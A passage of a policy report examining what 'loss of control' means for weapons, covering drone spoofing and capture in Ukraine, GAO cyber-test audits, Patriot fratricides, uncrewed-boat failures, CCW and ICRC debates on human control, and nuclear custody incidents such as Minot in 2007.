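The unit has also impersonated Russian operators. For a time it could send a false instruction that made a drone disconnect from its controller and try to reconnect. The drone accepted the command as genuine, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground, so the Ukrainians gained only wreckage. "They didn't expect to lose control of their drones", the officer said of the Russians, who then began to route their flights around the position. Laichter and Moroziuk relied on the unit for this account, though they saw its maps of Russian flight paths from before and after it deployed the equipment.

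According to Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026), Russian equipment in the Kaliningrad region was jamming and spoofing GPS in early November 2026, which affected the flight paths of Ukrainian attack drones. A drone that drifts off its path is partly out of its owner's control, but the drift is not evidence that Russia chose where it went.

Russian and Ukrainian forces collect drones that come down intact and examine some of them. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the components of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. It carried a commercial Nvidia computing module and, according to the agency, could find and select targets by itself. An enemy who has the hardware can learn how much a weapon does without its operator, which is hard to tell from watching it fly.

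Other drones are captured and put back into service by the opposing side, and makers have taken steps to prevent this. Vikram Mittal reported in *Forbes* in April 2025 that some Ukrainian drones carried malicious software meant for whoever captured them. Depending on the version, it could damage the port used to connect a computer, block attempts to reprogram the drone, or expose the new operator's location. The report drew on a video that circulated on Russian social media, so it is reasonable evidence that such drones existed, though not of how many there were. These improvised anti-tamper measures are meant to keep a captor from using a drone after its original operator has lost it.

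### What auditors found when testers attacked US weapons

Wartime accounts mostly describe radio attacks, whose effects people can see. Software break-ins are harder to observe. For the United States, the best public evidence of them comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2018) reviewed tests in which the Pentagon's own specialists attacked weapons under development. Between 2012 and 2017, these specialists routinely found vulnerabilities in nearly all the systems they tested that could have compromised a weapon's mission.

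In one test, two people got into a system in an hour and took a day to gain full control of it. In another, the attackers could watch the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system. Both cases come close to takeover. A third team rebooted a system, which briefly put it out of action. The operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.

Programme officials told GAO that some results were unrealistic, for instance because the testers had access that an outsider would not have. That is a fair complaint about some tests, but the testers also faced limits of time and scope that a foreign intelligence service would not. GAO withheld the weapons' names for secrecy, so readers cannot tell how many were uncrewed or autonomous. The audit measured what friendly testers could do, so it does not show whether any enemy had done the same.

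GAO returned to the subject in March 2021 and found that the department had improved its guidance and was testing weapons' cybersecurity more often. But three of the five contracts GAO examined had contained no cybersecurity requirements when awarded. A contractor that builds what the contract specifies may not be liable to the government for vulnerabilities it leaves in the weapon. The rules in Directive 3000.09 on resisting interference therefore have little effect until the department writes them into its weapons contracts.

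### Failures with no enemy hand

The Patriot, an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although no enemy had interfered with the system in either case. In March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed its crew of two. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

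The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were very broad. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, thought they were under attack, and fired. The British Ministry of Defence classed the loss as an aircraft accident when it published the findings.

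In the second case, the Patriot system misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the 2012 directive, describes what happened next. The soldiers received an order to ready their launchers, which was not an order to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

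In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, classed the shootdowns as fratricide, the military term for killing one's own side. It found that Patriot was largely automatic and that its operators were "trained to trust the system's software". The design suited a heavy missile attack, in which people would be too slow. In Iraq there were few enemy missiles and some 41,000 friendly sorties, so even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone. The task force wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

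Directive 3000.09 would class these as unintended engagements, but it is less clear that anyone lost control. The crew that fired on the Tornado had the formal ability to stop the engagement and chose not to use it, because the system had given them false information. The F/A-18 case is closer to the ordinary meaning of losing control, because the people in charge did not intend to fire at that moment, although they had selected the mode that made firing possible.

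These deaths are hard to reconcile with CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), one of the better-known defences of autonomy in weapons. In it, the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work wrote that such systems had operated "safely and reliably in combat for eight decades", and cited Patriot as one that can revert quickly to human control. Patriot can do this, but the option is of little use to a crew with a minute to act and no reason to doubt what the screen shows.

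On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at South Africa's Lohatlha training ground, a twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of position while firing and hit soldiers at the neighbouring guns, killing nine people and wounding 14. The people nearest the gun had no time to stop it. The military inquiry, whose findings the defence minister presented in early 2008, attributed the accident to a mechanical failure caused by a small metal pin that had sheared. Early press coverage had speculated about a computer error and wrote of a "robot cannon", but the gun's capacity to aim itself was apparently not to blame. This was a loss of control in the sense of handling, as when a pilot loses control of an aircraft in a stall.

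The US Navy's trials of uncrewed boats in 2025 caused no deaths, but the boats failed in several ways. Reuters reported in August that a boat built by BlackSea Technologies had suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support vessel and throwing its captain into the water. He was rescued. Some weeks later, off California, one drone boat stalled during a test and another ran into its side, rode up over its deck and fell back into the sea. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

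*The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 on a different failure, from an exercise that May. More than a dozen drone boats running software from the defence company Anduril rejected their inputs and went idle, as they were designed to do after a fault. They drifted, endangering other vessels, until sailors could recover them. Nobody could direct the boats for several hours, although no enemy had acted. Navy personnel later reported safety violations and warned of possible loss of life if nothing changed. The incident partly resembles loss of control in the AI sense, though the boats had no purpose of their own and only drifted.

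### The link as a weakness and a safeguard

A radio link lets an operator call off an attack, but an enemy can jam it or break into it. Designers can prevent hijacking through the link by leaving it out, but operators then lose that way of recalling the weapon.

After the 1991 Gulf War, engineers developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small flying munition, to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. According to CNAS, defence leaders worried that it would attack the wrong thing, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would also have raised the cost and introduced "new operational vulnerabilities". The munition passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it.

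The case for doing without a link to an operator is strongest when a weapon acts quickly and over a small area. Work's example is a bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which picks out an armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators, who would have almost no time to decide. A commander can predict fairly well what such a weapon will hit, but predictions get worse the longer a weapon searches, because a school bus or a friendly patrol can enter an area that was empty at launch. This is a good reason for the time limit that has been in Directive 3000.09 since 2012, and for the area limit that the 2023 version added.

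In Ukraine, jamming is pushing designers towards weapons that need no link. Russia's long-range Shahed drones, an Iranian design it also builds as the Geran, have used radio relays that let operators adjust strikes in flight. Zakharchenko (2026), in *Belarus Relay Shutdown Limits Russia’s Real-Time Control of Shahed Drones, Ukraine Says*, reported that this became less effective after relay stations in Belarus stopped operating. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reported that by October some of the drones could navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, which reduces their need for satellite signals.

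In early December 2026, autonomous drones still struck Kyiv even though two zones of electronic defence were blocking drones that relied on GPS or radio control, Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. The jamming forced drones to select targets with their on-board systems, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). Beskrestnov said in Stanovych's *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (2026) that jamming could not redirect the drones, and that those knocked off course hit wherever they happened to be.

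All three reports rely on one official, and none is a study of where the drones fell. But if Beskrestnov is right, the defenders have taken away much of the Russian operators' control without gaining any themselves, and the drones still endanger people on the ground. The operators also couldn't recall a drone in this state if the two governments agreed to a ceasefire while it was in the air.

A vehicle without a command link can still be taken over. The Texas team moved its drone through the navigation signals, and a corrupted component could work without any signal. If designers keep the link, they have to choose in advance how the vehicle will respond if the link fails, and an adversary or bad luck can make any response backfire. A Ukrainian unit held Russian drones in place by using their retreat towards their last good signal. Iran says it exploited the RQ-170's return to base. The Navy's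 boats stopped, which is usually the safest choice, but they became obstacles. Drones that carry on to the target are the hardest to interfere with, but also the hardest to call back.

Encryption and authentication soften the trade-off by making commands harder to forge, although they do not prevent jamming. Both sides in Ukraine also fly large numbers of small drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. An enemy cannot jam the signal in the cable or break in by radio, and the pilot can still abort an attack until the last moment. However, the cable limits the drone's range and movement, and it can snag or break.

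## How do other states and international forums speak of control over weapons?

International talks on autonomous weapons have mostly been about whether people control the use of force, including whether they can call off an attack. Delegates have spent much less time on how owners keep other people from getting their weapons.

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a group of governmental experts. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

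### The eleven principles of 2019

In November 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, lettered (a) to (k). Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reproduce the full list in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons (a). Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine (b). The interaction between people and weapons should ensure lawful use (c), and the weapons should operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control" (d).

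States must also check whether a new weapon would be illegal (e), assess and reduce risks during its development (g), and consider how the technology might help them uphold the law (h). The last three principles are that states should not describe the weapons as if they were human (i) or hamper peaceful technology (j), and that the CCW is a suitable framework (k).

Principle (f) comes closest to the American concern with capture. Under it, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", the risk that terrorist groups will acquire the weapons, and the risk of proliferation. The principle covers more than takeover because it includes spoofing.

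The principle is much weaker than Directive 3000.09, which requires American designers to build in safeguards and testers to attack them. Under the principle, states need only "consider" the risks, and only when they develop or acquire a weapon, so it does not cover monitoring after the weapon enters service. It mentions terrorists but not enemy armies, which are more likely to capture a weapon on a battlefield.

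Article 36, a British group that works for public scrutiny of weapons, thought the principle added little. Richard Moyes wrote in its *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) that the principle simply asserted a general need for states to manage access to their weapons, and could apply to any weapon. This criticism is fair for guards and locks but less convincing for hacking, because a hijacked autonomous weapon, unlike a stolen rifle, could go on finding targets with little help from its captor.

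### Human control or human judgment?

Most states in the talks say they want to preserve "human control", and many add the word "meaningful". "Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, but it roughly means that the people who use a weapon understand it and its surroundings, and can limit what it does, well enough to be answerable for the result. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, is the concept's most influential supporter. In its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC called on states to act to preserve meaningful human control.

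The best argument for the term starts from existing law. Before an attack, people have to judge whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, which they cannot do without knowing what the weapon will hit. The ICRC therefore holds that users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. It does not think the law necessarily requires direct control over the weapon. Panama's delegate added that human control makes it possible to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's actions would amount to a war crime.

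The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which appears in both versions of Directive 3000.09. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the United States and Australia have objected to "control" because it can be interpreted in different and even contradictory ways. A US working paper from August 2018 argued that an operator may control every aspect of a weapon but exercise very little judgment if they reflexively press a button to approve whatever the machine recommends. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was in roughly this position.

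The example shows that control is not enough without judgment, but control may still be needed because the situation can change after launch. The American position is most defensible when combined with limits on time and area, such as those in the 2023 directive. The ICRC's version of control is less demanding than its critics suggest, since it does not require anyone to steer the weapon.

The two sides are therefore closer in substance than in vocabulary. They differ more on who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under the American phrase, each government judges what is "appropriate" for its own weapons, while the ICRC wants binding international limits.

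### How the wording changed in 2026

The dispute has shaped every major text from the talks. The experts' 2019 report dropped "human control" as a standalone phrase because the US delegation insisted. In 2023 the parties asked the experts to agree on elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. This left open whether the instrument would be binding.

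The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, tried to combine the two terms, and his draft came to include "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked delegations in 2025 whether the phrase meant people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selected a target.

At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, he proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgment". "Human" had seemed to apply to both nouns, but in the new order it applies only to judgment, so software limits or a weapon's design could more easily count as control. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest continuing human control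 over a weapon in operation, and Britain argued that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls that armed forces use. Greece and Canada preferred the original order but were willing to accept the new one.

Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". An air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Bangladesh had the opposite concern, that indirect control could make human involvement "merely remote or procedural".

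Delegates also disagreed about whether the practical measures in the draft were compulsory. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, whereas the ICRC said all of them were required for autonomous weapons. The ICRC added that the measures were already quite loose, since they set no maximum area or duration and some required only that a user *can* impose a limit.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch said its elements included a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, with measures for exercising them. Before adoption, Türkiye had said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct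 control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. The agreement is limited, because states can accept the same words and still disagree about whether they have to change anything.

The report's definition of an autonomous weapon may prove more important. In den Bosch said it depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had rejected wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, whether a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review depends on the modes its designers intend. The CCW definition would seem to cover a drone that could choose its own targets, even if its makers never meant it to.

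The final session did less to stop weapons passing into the wrong hands. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS, would have had states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. On 3 September, In den Bosch dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept the treaty-like word "shall", while "should" might weaken existing obligations.

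Even the December wording was aimed at owners who hold unlawful weapons, but lawful weapons can be stolen too. Armenia came closer to the American concern when it regretted that the revised text did not address the risks of transfer and "possible diversion", meaning that weapons end up with someone other than the intended recipient, but it was content to leave the matter for later work.

ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also warns, as a supporting argument, that armed groups, criminals or terrorists might acquire autonomous weapons designed to attack people. It proposes prohibiting such weapons altogether so that none exist to be stolen, whereas American policy relies on locks and encryption.

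### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to open treaty negotiations. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a mandate to finish a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

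JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

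Swiss officials, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who acknowledged that the glass could look half full or half empty. For now, the experts' agreed wording, "control and human judgment", is not binding.

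### Britain, China, Russia and NATO

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and so avoids both of the rival terms. "Involvement" could cover decisions in design as well as at the moment of attack. The statement does use "human control" in a more general principle for military AI, which calls for clearly defined means of exercising that control throughout a system's life. This is consistent with Britain's argument in Geneva that control is exercised over the whole life of a weapon. The statement also requires military AI to be reliable, robust and secure, which covers outside interference but does not make capture a separate category of harm.

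China's definition is the closest to the AI sense of loss of control, because it describes a weapon that nobody controls, not one that someone has captured. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, China proposed five characteristics for the weapons of concern: they were lethal, operated without human control throughout a task, could not be terminated once started, killed indiscriminately, and could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. In a second paper, from 2022, it called weapons acceptable if they remained under human control and people could suspend them at any time.

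The definition is also so narrow that a ban based on it might prohibit almost nothing that anyone plans to build, because few armed forces would want a weapon they could never stop. India similarly suggested in 2019 that a key characteristic should be the ability to learn or to redefine a mission independently, a criterion that Costa Rica and Peru found too restrictive.

Russia readily uses the term "control", which the United States resists. In September 2026 its delegate called human control over the functioning of these weapons an important element in complying with the law, but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. Russia also saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Whether a government prefers "control" or "judgment" therefore does not reliably show how strict a rule it would accept.

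NATO's 2021 AI strategy deals with both kinds of danger. Its principle of governability, like the Pentagon's, calls for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy also warns that hostile states and groups may try to exploit flaws in the allies' AI, and commits the allies to protect it from interference, manipulation and sabotage.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

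The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. It is voluntary and covers all military AI, including systems that are not weapons. Endorsing states should keep the use of military AI within a responsible human chain of command and have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The declaration also calls for security testing, but it mainly addresses systems that fail while their rightful owner is using them.

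The first version appeared in The Hague at a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a *Blueprint for Action*, which affirmed that humans remain responsible for military AI and called for controls to prevent irresponsible actors from acquiring and misusing it. China did not endorse the blueprint. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, which again affirmed human responsibility over AI weapons. The United States and China did not sign.

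### Who might gain or lose control?

In most of these texts, the people responsible for a weapon lose control and nobody in particular gains it. A new holder or an intruder appears in only a few, usually alongside other concerns.

| Text | Who might gain or lose control | Over what |
|---|---|---|
| CCW principles (b) to (d), 2019 | Commanders and operators lose it | Decisions to use force |
| CCW principle (f), 2019 | Hackers, terrorists or other new holders gain it | The weapon and its data |
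| CCW experts' report, 2026 | Commanders and operators lose it | The use of the weapon and its effects |
| ICRC working paper, 2026 | Users lose it; armed groups and criminals may gain it | The effects of an attack; the weapon |
| British policy, 2022 | Commanders and operators lose it | Weapons that select and attack targets |
| Chinese CCW papers, 2018 and 2022 | Everyone loses it | A weapon that nobody can stop |
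| Russian statement, 2026 | Human operators lose it | The functioning of the weapon |
| NATO strategy, 2021 | Operators lose it; adversaries may interfere | Military AI systems |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | The responsible chain of command loses it | Military AI that behaves in unintended ways |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Responsible humans lose it; irresponsible actors gain it | Military AI, including weapons |

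## What counts as losing control of a nuclear weapon?

When US officials write of "loss of control" over a nuclear weapon, they mostly mean loss of custody, where the people responsible for the weapon no longer hold it, whether or not anyone else could set it off. Stix and colleagues cite four nuclear documents as examples of adversaries gaining control of a weapon, but the phrase is often broader and can apply before anyone else has the weapon.

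### The exact words

Two of the four documents concern other countries' arsenals. One is the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* of 2006, a survey of defence strategy that Congress then required every four years. The department thought that several states with weapons of mass destruction (WMD), though not necessarily hostile, could face "internal instability and loss of control over their weapons", but it did not specify who would get them. It said one of the greatest dangers was that a nuclear state "may lose control of some of its weapons to terrorists". It wanted US forces to be ready to act if a state lost control of its weapons, "especially nuclear devices".

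The other is the *Strategy for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction*, in which the Department of Defense (2014) warned of crises involving "the theft or loss of control of weapons or material of concern". Material of concern means enough weapons-usable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material to make a weapon or its critical components. A state can therefore lose control in this sense while all its finished weapons are safe. The department added that such crises "could lead to acquisition by hostile actors", so it evidently thought control could be lost before a hostile actor had the weapons.

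Under the 2014 strategy, the department would also assume after a loss of control that any hostile group that acquired the weapons planned to use them. It considered such groups difficult to deter, and the assumption meant that commanders would not have to debate a thief's intentions while the weapon was being moved. The department intended to act with partners where possible and alone if necessary.

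The remaining two documents govern American weapons. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Security Manual* (2016), which is public only in redacted form, commanders must prevent several harms, including "loss of control, capture or theft, and unauthorized use". The separate mention of capture suggests that "loss of control" does not simply mean capture, but only weakly, because lists in military rules often overlap. The manual's objectives for the whole security programme include preventing loss of control but do not list capture or theft separately, so the phrase presumably covers both there. The glossary does not define the term, but the best reading is that it is broad and includes capture.

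The manual requires commanders to maintain "complete and positive physical U.S. custody and control" at all times unless a competent authority approves a transfer. An intruder who gets close enough to tamper with a weapon has gained unauthorized access, even without moving it, and guards must then take "any and all actions necessary to regain control". The word "regain" implies that access alone can be enough to end control. An attacker who fires at the weapon from outside the protected area does not have access.

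Under Directive 3150.08, the Department of Defense's *DoD Response to U.S. Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2020), a loss of control changes a weapon's official status. Officials must consider it "an improvised nuclear device at the moment of loss of control". That term usually suggests a terrorist's homemade bomb, not a factory-built warhead. The reason for applying it here may be that responders cannot know what someone has done to a warhead once it has left custody. The department does not give this reason, but it fits another rule in the same paragraph, which requires officials to approach every incident as a possible hostile act until they establish otherwise. It also fits the older Dictionary definition of an improvised nuclear device, which covered any nuclear weapon outside the control of a competent custodian.

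Three of the four documents have successors. Congress replaced the four-yearly review with a National Defense Strategy. In its new WMD strategy, the Department of Defense (2023) shifted its attention from fragile states to China and Russia and no longer lists managing the risks from failed states as a priority. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Security Manual* (2022) is a controlled document. The public website has only a notice with its title and date, so outsiders cannot tell whether it keeps the 2016 wording. The 2020 directive appears to be the latest version.

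The Department of Defense's more recent instruction on nuclear weapon safety and security, *DoDI 3150.02* (2024), includes a standard for preventing unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that may result in the loss of a weapon or its unauthorized arming or launch.

### Accidents, incidents and code names

The owner of a nuclear weapon can lose different kinds of control over it, depending on what goes wrong. When a state collapses or its army revolts, the government may lose authority over the units guarding its weapons, even if every warhead is still in its bunker. If a thief or hostile force seizes a weapon, the owner loses custody of it. After an accident, a weapon may be missing even though nobody else has it. In February 1958, for example, the crew of a damaged B-47 bomber dropped a hydrogen bomb into the sea near Savannah, Georgia, and searchers never found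 it. After a lapse in accounting, a weapon may be in friendly hands while the records show it somewhere else.

US rules distinguish accidents from deliberate acts, but not consistently. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.08* (2013) is a manual mainly about accidents, while its *DoD Response to U.S. Nuclear Weapon Incidents* (2010) deals with incidents. The glossary of the 2020 directive defines a nuclear weapon incident as "an intentional act" that attempts such things as theft, unauthorized movement or loss of control, and that involves suspected crime or terrorism. But the start of the same directive uses "incidents" to cover both accidents and incidents.

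If another bomb went missing after a mid-air collision, the loss would be an incident under the collective usage but not under the glossary's definition. Under the collective usage, officials would have to treat the bomb as an improvised nuclear device from the moment they lost control of it. This broader usage makes more sense for that rule, since responders are supposed to assume the worst before they know the cause.

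Military units report nuclear events under code names, so that headquarters can tell at once how serious they are:

- "Broken Arrow" is a nuclear weapon accident, such as a crash, a fire or the dropping of a bomb in an emergency, that creates no risk of war.
- "Empty Quiver" is the seizure, theft or loss of a nuclear weapon.
- "Bent Spear" is a significant incident that falls short of those two.
- "Dull Sword" is a less serious safety problem.
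- "Nucflash" is an accidental or unauthorized launch or detonation that could start a war.

Empty Quiver is the code closest to "loss of control", but the match isn't exact, because an intruder standing beside a warhead may have ended the guards' control without stealing anything. The codes also cover only American weapons, so none applies to the collapse of a foreign nuclear state.

### Recapture and recovery

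The manual distinguishes two ways of regaining control, according to where the weapon is. Recapture means taking the weapon back from a hostile force or unauthorized person while it is still within the site, installation or transport route where they seized it. Recovery means regaining control of it anywhere beyond those boundaries, which includes finding it if nobody knows where it is.

The guards already at the site are mainly responsible for recapturing a weapon, and they must act fast. Commanders must have a recapture plan for each site and practice it, and a response force normally has at least 15 members. The Department of Defense instructs security forces not to let concern about radioactive contamination deter them from stopping the adversary. Its manual also provides for emergency destruction, which makes a weapon useless without causing a nuclear explosion.

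Recovery can take much longer and involve many more organizations. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell. Searchers found three on land within about a day, but the US Navy needed about 80 days to raise the fourth from the seabed. Under the 2020 directive, an operations officer on the Joint Staff can immediately send specialized crisis teams on the defence secretary's behalf. The nearest military installation supplies the first force to secure the scene. The Federal Bureau of Investigation leads the federal law enforcement response, and the State Department coordinates help to foreign governments.

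### Which kind of control failed?

Authority, custody, knowledge of a weapon's location and the ability to detonate it can fail separately, as four cases show.

| Case | Custody | Authority | Knowledge of location | Ability to detonate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, 1961 | Kept by officers who obeyed Paris | Challenged by rebel generals | Kept | Kept by the test team |
| Soviet arsenal after 1991 | Divided among four states | Disputed, chiefly by Kyiv and Moscow | Doubtful for some material | Kept by Moscow for long-range missiles |
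| Minot, 2007 | Kept by the Air Force, without the required guards | Nobody had authorized moving live warheads | Lost for about 36 hours | No outsider gained it |
| Incirlik, 2016 | Kept by US forces | Kept by the United States, but disrupted on the Turkish side | Kept | No outsider gained it |

### Algeria, April 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, French generals who opposed Algerian independence began a revolt and seized Algiers. France had a nuclear device ready for testing at Reggane, in the Sahara, more than 1,000 kilometres to the south. The test team exploded it on 25 April, as the revolt was collapsing. The yield was less than one kiloton, below the 6 to 18 kilotons usually given as the expected range.

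In the best-known version, President Charles de Gaulle's government rushed the test to keep the device away from the rebels. By one account, the rebels had asked the officer in charge to save the bomb because it might be useful. Historians disagree about how much the revolt affected the timing. Preparations had begun before the generals revolted, and the low yield could have resulted from haste or an ordinary technical failure.

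The danger is also in dispute. The device was an experimental assembly, and France had no nuclear bomb in service until 1964. The rebels would probably have needed the test team's help to explode it, and they had no obvious way to deliver it to a target. It might still have helped them bargain with the French government, which would not necessarily have known what they could do with it.

Authority over the bomb failed when officers in the Sahara had to decide whether to obey the government or the generals in Algiers. Their choice determined who had the bomb. Those holding it obeyed the government, so custody never changed. If de Gaulle did hurry the test, he removed the risk by detonating the device, a more drastic remedy than the non-nuclear destruction that US rules provide for.

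### The Soviet arsenal after 1991

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it left behind roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads. Long-range, or strategic, weapons were based in four of the new states: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory and Kazakhstan about 1,400, while Belarus had some 80 mobile missiles with one warhead each. Russia had moved the shorter-range tactical weapons back to its own territory by May 1992. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

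The four governments agreed at the end of December 1991 that the Russian president could use the weapons only with the consent of the other three leaders. In practice, Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine took administrative command of the strategic forces on its soil in 1992 and asked officers there to swear loyalty to Kyiv. Ukraine had growing influence over the people who guarded the weapons, but it could not launch them.

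Scholars still argue about whether Ukraine could have taken control of the weapons from Moscow. It had a large missile factory and skilled engineers, who might have found a way around the Russian launch controls. But it had no industry for making and maintaining warheads, and estimates of the time it would have needed range from months to years. The situation was more dangerous if Ukraine needed only months, because Moscow's control would then have been temporary. If it needed years and a new industry, the dispute was mostly about ownership and what Ukraine should get in return for giving up the weapons.

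The proven thefts involved material rather than weapons. In 1992, an engineer at the Luch research plant near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. He took amounts small enough to fall within the plant's accepted margin of accounting error, so nobody noticed the loss, and the police caught him by chance. His theft shows why the 2014 strategy covers material as well as finished weapons.

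The evidence for missing bombs is much weaker. In 1997, Alexander Lebed, a former secretary of Russia's Security Council, claimed that the country could not account for scores of suitcase-sized nuclear weapons. Russian officials denied it, Lebed's figures changed, and no such weapon has publicly turned up. Most specialists doubt the story, but poor Soviet record-keeping made it hard to disprove. The United States paid for much of the work to secure and dismantle the former Soviet arsenal through its Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which the Department of Defense still considered critical to reducing WMD risks in 2023.

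### Minot, August 2007

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The missiles were being retired and should have carried dummy warheads, but six had live nuclear ones. The bomber stood at Minot overnight with only ordinary security and flew the next day to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where it sat for about nine hours before a munitions crew noticed the warheads. In all, the warheads went without the required nuclear security for about 36 hours.

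Investigators found that the storage crew had not verified all the missiles and that the bomber's navigator had inspected only those under one wing, which happened to be the dummies. A Defense Science Board task force led by the retired general Larry Welch blamed a long decline in the Air Force's attention to its nuclear mission. The Air Force removed several commanders. In June 2008, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, dismissed the service's civilian and military heads after this and a second failure, in which the Air Force had mistakenly shipped nuclear missile parts to Taiwan.

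The Air Force emphasized, correctly, that the warheads had never left its possession, and there was no evidence that anyone tried to steal them. Safety features made an accidental nuclear explosion very unlikely, so the more realistic dangers were theft from a lightly guarded aircraft and contamination after a crash.

But custody was of limited value because the custodians did not know what they had. Nobody knew the six warheads were missing, so nobody could have started a search for them. Accidental possession of this kind does not meet the 2016 manual's standard of "complete and positive" custody and control. Press accounts identified the event as a Bent Spear, but it would not be an incident under the narrow definition in the 2020 glossary, because the unauthorized movement was a mistake and involved no suspected crime or terrorism.

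### Incirlik, July 2016

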